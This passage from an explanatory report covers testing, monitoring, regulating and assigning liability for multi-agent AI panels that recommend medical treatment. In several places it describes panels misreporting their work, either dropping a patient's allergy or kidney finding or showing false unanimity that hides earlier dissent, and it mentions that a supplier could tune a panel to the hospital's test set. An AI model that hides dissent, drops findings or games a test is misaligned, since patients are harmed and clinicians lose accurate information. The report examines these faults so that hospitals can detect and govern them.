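A supplier's results come from other hospitals, whose records may be organised differently. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes a researcher's warning that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. A panel might fail locally because, for example, the hospital stores old letters as scans or reports kidney function under an unfamiliar abbreviation. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

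Silent trials can fill that gap, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that they vary widely and have no formal guidance. A hospital therefore has to write its own protocol, which should set the number of cases, the reviewers and the pass marks in advance.

A low average error rate can hide a group of patients for whom the panel is dangerous. If 30 of the 300 patients in the clean run had failing kidneys, the upper bound on the error rate for them is about 10%. The hospital should add more cases from such groups to the replay, where it can choose the patients. Patients with kidney failure, pregnant patients and children are obvious candidates because kidney function, pregnancy and age affect the choice of drug and dose. Patients with sparse records, or with letters in another language, might expose different faults. The hospital should also check results separately by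 race and sex, because Fan and colleagues cite studies in which language models repeated racial misconceptions about medicine and showed racial and gender bias in their diagnoses.

### Re-testing after a change

A safety case covers only the version the hospital tested. The two models in the head and neck study received the same cases, but one matched the team on whether to aim for cure or palliation in 94% of them and the other in 59%. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* also compared two widely used models. One agreed substantially with the team's decisions, while the other was more cautious and agreed less. A panel may therefore perform differently after its supplier replaces the underlying model, even if the product name stays the same.

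Prompts and roles need the same control as models, given how much the chair's instructions changed the decisions in the spine surgery experiment. The guidelines that the agents search need it too. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking a model before silent evaluation begins. Locking is difficult if the supplier uses another company's online model, which may change without notice. A contract should require the supplier to announce every change and keep the previous version available in case the new one does worse.

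A hospital can keep a fixed set of past cases for re-testing the panel when it changes, including every case in which the panel has failed before. Reviewers run the old and new versions on the set and concentrate on the cases where the answers differ. The hospital should hide part of the set from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the panel to it. This re-test may be enough for a small correction to a role description. A new model, a new specialist role or new instructions for the chair would justify another silent run, because the old uncertainty signal may no longer work.

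### Reporting incidents

Testing before launch will miss some faults, so staff need a way to report them and somebody needs the authority to suspend the panel. Each report should include the versions of the models and prompts, the documents every agent received, the initial and final votes, the screen the clinician saw and the clinician's decision. Without this record, investigators can't tell whether an agent overlooked the allergy letter or the software never loaded it. Staff should also report near misses, such as a doctor noticing in time that cefalexin is dangerous for the patient, because they reveal the same faults as cases where the danger goes unnoticed.

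Incident reports will undercount omissions because people rarely report what they haven't noticed, so reviewers should also compare a random sample of recommendations with the full records. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice, so hospitals have few tested examples to copy.

### Reporting guidelines and safety standards

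Two guidelines set out what researchers should report about a study. DECIDE-AI covers the early evaluation of decision-support systems in live clinical use. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, DECIDE-AI suits products that change during deployment, work closely with clinicians and need safety monitoring. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop, tune or evaluate language models.

Fan and colleagues find that no current guideline fully covers communication between agents. They recommend that reports under DECIDE-AI include logs of actions, overrides, abstentions and escalations, and that reports under TRIPOD-LLM specify prompts, tools, model versions and access dates. A study of a panel should also publish the initial votes and the chair's instructions, and describe what each agent received. Following a guideline makes a study easier to judge, but doesn't make the panel safe.

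In England, two NHS standards cover the safety of the product itself. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, while DCB0160 requires the hospitals and other organisations that deploy the software to assess the risks of using it in their own setting. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, manufacturers should keep a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. These duties continue through version upgrades, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*.

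A hospital can ask the manufacturer for its Clinical Safety Case Report. The NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service advises hospitals to check it for transferred controls, which are precautions that the manufacturer leaves to the hospital. For a panel, these controls need the closest reading. If the manufacturer relies on "the clinician reviews the recommendation" to catch cases where the panel has lost a patient's allergy, the hospital becomes responsible for a control that performed poorly in trials with planted errors. The hospital's own safety case would then have to show that its doctors have the time and information to review recommendations properly.

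The current versions of both standards date from 2018. Patient Safety Learning argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that they were designed for predictable software with fixed logic. NHS England's own focus groups identified AI governance and complex interactions between systems as gaps. Both criticisms apply to panels, which can give different answers to the same case and often lose findings between agents. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

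A hospital can already enter each handover between agents in its hazard log. One entry might be "the chair omits a treatment-changing finding". One cause would be that the chair never receives the patient's record. The control would be a fixed rule that adds allergies and kidney function to every report. The hospital would also track the share of treatment-changing findings that reach the recommendation.

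## What regulators require and who answers for errors

Before using a panel, a hospital needs to know whether a regulator must authorise it. That depends mainly on whether the panel counts as a medical device, a term that countries define differently.

### When American law exempts decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

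1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

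Many panels fail the first condition. If a radiology agent reads a CT scan, the panel is a device, but an agent that reads only the radiologist's written report meets the condition. A single laboratory result, such as the INR of the woman with the bladder infection, counts as medical information, while continuous readings from a glucose sensor count as a pattern.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates which products the agency will pursue.

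The biggest change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The 2022 version treated such software as a device because it did not offer the clinician a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that this software still fails the third condition. The agency has only chosen not to regulate it, and could reverse that decision.

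One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A panel that advises on bladder infections could be similar. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. A unanimous vote by the panel wouldn't establish that, since every agent in the invented case approved the wrong drug.

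The agency also moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may be exempt from regulation, while software that predicts one in the next 24 hours is a device. A panel intended for emergencies, such as the one that advised on the breathless man's scan, is therefore probably a device, even if it explains its advice well.

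### Whether a summary reveals the basis

For a panel that reads only text and has no urgent uses, the fourth condition is the difficult one. It is unclear whether a clinician who sees the chair's summary, but not the votes or the dissent, can review the basis for the recommendation.

A developer could argue that a doctor can judge the advice without reading the panel's discussion. The law concerns the basis for the recommendation, not the discussion that produced it. A summary that lists the patient's findings, cites a dated guideline and explains how the patient meets its criteria gives the doctor what she needs. The FDA also wants software to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the user. And because an agent's written reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, a transcript of the debate is doubtful evidence of the basis.

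The FDA's examples support showing clinicians where a panel's agents disagreed. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth condition partly because the clinician can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation, and partly because it discloses too little about its inputs and training data. Software that ranks treatments for depression fails because it does not provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show considerations such as contraindications. An overruled agent's warning about a patient's kidneys is such a consideration. The FDA also recommends telling the clinician what is known and unknown about the patient, and a panel that reports "All specialists agree" conceals an unknown if its agents disagreed at first.

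The second argument is stronger whenever the summary leaves out a finding that could change the decision. The breathless man's doctor could not properly review the advice to do a contrast CT because the report omitted his kidney function, and adding only the "two to one" vote would not have been enough. A report that included his kidney function, the guideline's advice on contrast dye, and the alternative scans might have met the condition without the votes. But chairs do drop such findings, so a developer that relies on the summary alone takes both a legal and a clinical risk, and showing the dissent and its evidence is safer.

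This is an interpretation, because the FDA has not published a position on panels. Covington describes the guidance as silent on AI. The guidance does mention "AI/ML techniques" as one approach a label might describe, but it doesn't explain how a generative model could satisfy the fourth condition.

A panel can also meet the condition and still mislead doctors, because the legal test is whether the software is intended to enable review, not whether clinicians do the review. The trials with planted errors described earlier suggest that they often don't. The FDA does not examine an exempt panel's advice before it reaches a hospital, so exemption is not evidence of safety.

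### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments and changes no rules. It would apply to panels that are medical devices. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. A panel that recommends a drug would fall in the middle of the first scale, because it directs a clinician's action without carrying it out. Its place on the second scale would depend on the patients and the drugs.

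Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a detailed account of the proposed tests. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device companies and favours the paper's direction, but several of the details matter for panels:

- Developers would test the final product as configured, and not just the underlying model. For a panel, that should include the chair's instructions and the voting rule.
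- False confidence about contested information would count as a safety failure. A panel that turns a split into unanimity without new evidence could fail this test.
- Testers would repeat runs and reword the inputs to see whether the answer changes.
- The agency asks how to handle changes that the underlying model's supplier makes without the device company's involvement.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. This approach is particularly weak for panels because routine monitoring can easily miss omissions.

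The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Innolitics names one product with a language model, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes UpDoc as a conversational model wrapped around a fixed protocol, with clinicians supervising, which makes it a poor precedent for a panel whose models choose the treatment themselves.

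### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for reviewable advice. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a device, even if it shows the doctor every vote. Software that informs such decisions usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

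The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, which include any AI medical device that needs this independent assessment. That would cover most panels. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its advice. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and the measures for human oversight. A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

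The Act does not mention votes or dissent, but a provider could struggle to show that doctors can interpret a unanimous recommendation if the software hides that the agents initially disagreed.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so **the date for most panels is 2 August 2028**. The earlier date may apply to panels that triage emergency patients, because the Act lists emergency triage as a stand-alone use. Developers of such panels should take advice on which date applies.

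Sources differ on how long the delay is. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) describes a postponement from August 2026, while DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* gives the original date for devices as 2 August 2027. DLA Piper's date matches the original Act, which set a later start for regulated products than for the listed uses, so the delay for devices is one year.

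The postponement leaves the Medical Device Regulation fully in force. The AI Act generally exempts a high-risk system already on the market when its requirements take effect, until the maker significantly changes the design, so a hospital that buys a panel in 2027 should write the oversight requirements into the contract. The rules could change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework for medical AI and reduce the role of the AI Act.

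### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, software that listens to consultations is not a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. A panel's chair also writes summaries, but these summaries recommend treatment, so a developer couldn't rely on this exclusion.

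A panel can be classed as a medical device without anyone outside the company having checked it. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, found that many companies declare their own AI software to be Class I, the lowest-risk class. It suggested that some of these products need more oversight than registration before hospitals use them. A hospital should therefore ask which class a panel is in and who assessed it.

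The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they include staged authorisation, in which a new model first works under close supervision, and monitoring throughout a product's life. Both would suit panels, but the recommendations are still advisory. The government has promised a formal response.

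### China and the World Health Organization

China's National Medical Products Administration classifies medical AI partly by the data it processes. Under its 2021 principles, software that analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose is a medical device. If its algorithm is not yet well proven and it helps doctors decide on diagnosis or treatment, it belongs in the strictest class, Class III. Software that processes only other information, such as patients' complaints and the written conclusions of test reports, is not a medical device.

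Whether a panel needs approval could therefore depend on what it reads. One that reads a patient's CT scan would probably need Class III approval, while one that discusses the radiologist's written conclusion might need none, even if both recommended the same operation. The cefalexin error came entirely from written records, so the approval requirement would not cover it. The National Health Commission's separate 2022 rules for online care prohibit AI from replacing doctors in treating patients and from generating prescriptions automatically.

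The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments, developers and health services on large multi-modal models, but it has no power to approve or ban a panel. Its guidance, first published in 2024, warns about automation bias and recommends independent audits after release for models that health services use on a large scale, with results broken down by groups such as age and race. Such an audit of a panel would need access to the agents' exchanges as well as their final answers.

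### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Some principles of liability are well established. A doctor who takes advice from software still owes the patient reasonable care. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did and whether that opinion stands up to logical analysis. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and a hospital can also be liable for its own failings, such as introducing software without adequate checks. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a taskforce of senior English lawyers has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so the panel itself can't be sued.

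It is less clear how courts will apply these principles to a panel. No court appears to have decided how much checking a reasonable doctor must do when several AI specialists agree, or whether ignoring a panel's correct warning is negligent. It is also unsettled in English law whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the strict liability rules, which let a patient claim for a defect without proving negligence. Members of the UK's National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to adoption, according to its minutes.

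The table illustrates the general principles by applying them to the woman with the bladder infection. It does not predict how any court would rule.

| What happened | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed her allergy, but the doctor followed the advice to give cefalexin | Very exposed | Answers for the doctor as employer | Partly exposed, because the advice was still wrong |
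| The chair dropped the allergy and the screen showed only unanimous approval | Exposed, because doctors should ask about allergies before prescribing | As above, and for its own failings if its tests had revealed the fault | Very exposed |
| The hospital's system never sent the old letter to the panel | Exposed for the same reason | Very exposed | Depends on whether the software warned about missing documents |
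| The doctor rejected cefalexin but chose ciprofloxacin, and she bled | Depends on whether the choice was reasonable given her warfarin | Answers for the doctor as employer | Little exposed, because the doctor did not follow the advice |
| The panel rightly advised fosfomycin, but the doctor chose cefalexin | Very exposed | Answers for the doctor as employer | Little exposed |

In each case, a court would look at what a reasonable doctor would have done with the information available, so overriding a panel would not in itself establish or rule out liability. A written reason for the decision would help.

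In the United States, a device's regulatory route can affect whom a patient can sue. The Supreme Court has held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. The more common route, clearance based on similarity to an existing device, generally does not block them. A developer whose panel is exempt from device regulation has no FDA approval to use as a defense against such claims.

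Much of the public debate is about who *should* be liable. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that American provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their products' safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is strong for faults inside the panel, such as a chair that never receives the patient's record, but weaker when the hospital's letters are missing. The provider groups also have a stake in the outcome, because their members would otherwise bear more of the cost.

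According to HTN, the UK commission wants contracts to specify which risks the manufacturer and the health provider will each control, so that responsibility is shared and doesn't fall entirely on frontline staff. The commission also wants patients to have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. A contract can settle whether the hospital or the supplier pays, but it doesn't normally remove a patient's right to sue either. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has published guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply when AI is involved.

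### Votes and dissent as evidence

The first two rows of the table differ only in what the panel displayed. If the hospital has kept only the final recommendation, nobody can later tell which case occurred. A full log could show that the geriatrics agent mentioned the allergy, the chair left it out and the doctor never saw it, which would support a claim against the developer. Or it could show that the doctor opened the warning and prescribed cefalexin anyway.

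Keeping records is therefore a risk for anyone who might be sued, and a developer or hospital may be tempted not to. Not keeping them will soon be riskier for developers under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. China's Civil Code similarly presumes that a hospital is at fault if it conceals or destroys medical records, although it is uncertain whether a panel's log counts as a medical record.

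The minimum periods for keeping logs are much shorter than the time patients have to sue. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. In England, an adult usually has three years to bring a negligence claim, either from the injury or from when they learned of it, and children have longer. A hospital should therefore keep the initial votes, the dissent and a copy of the screen for as long as it keeps the patient's record.
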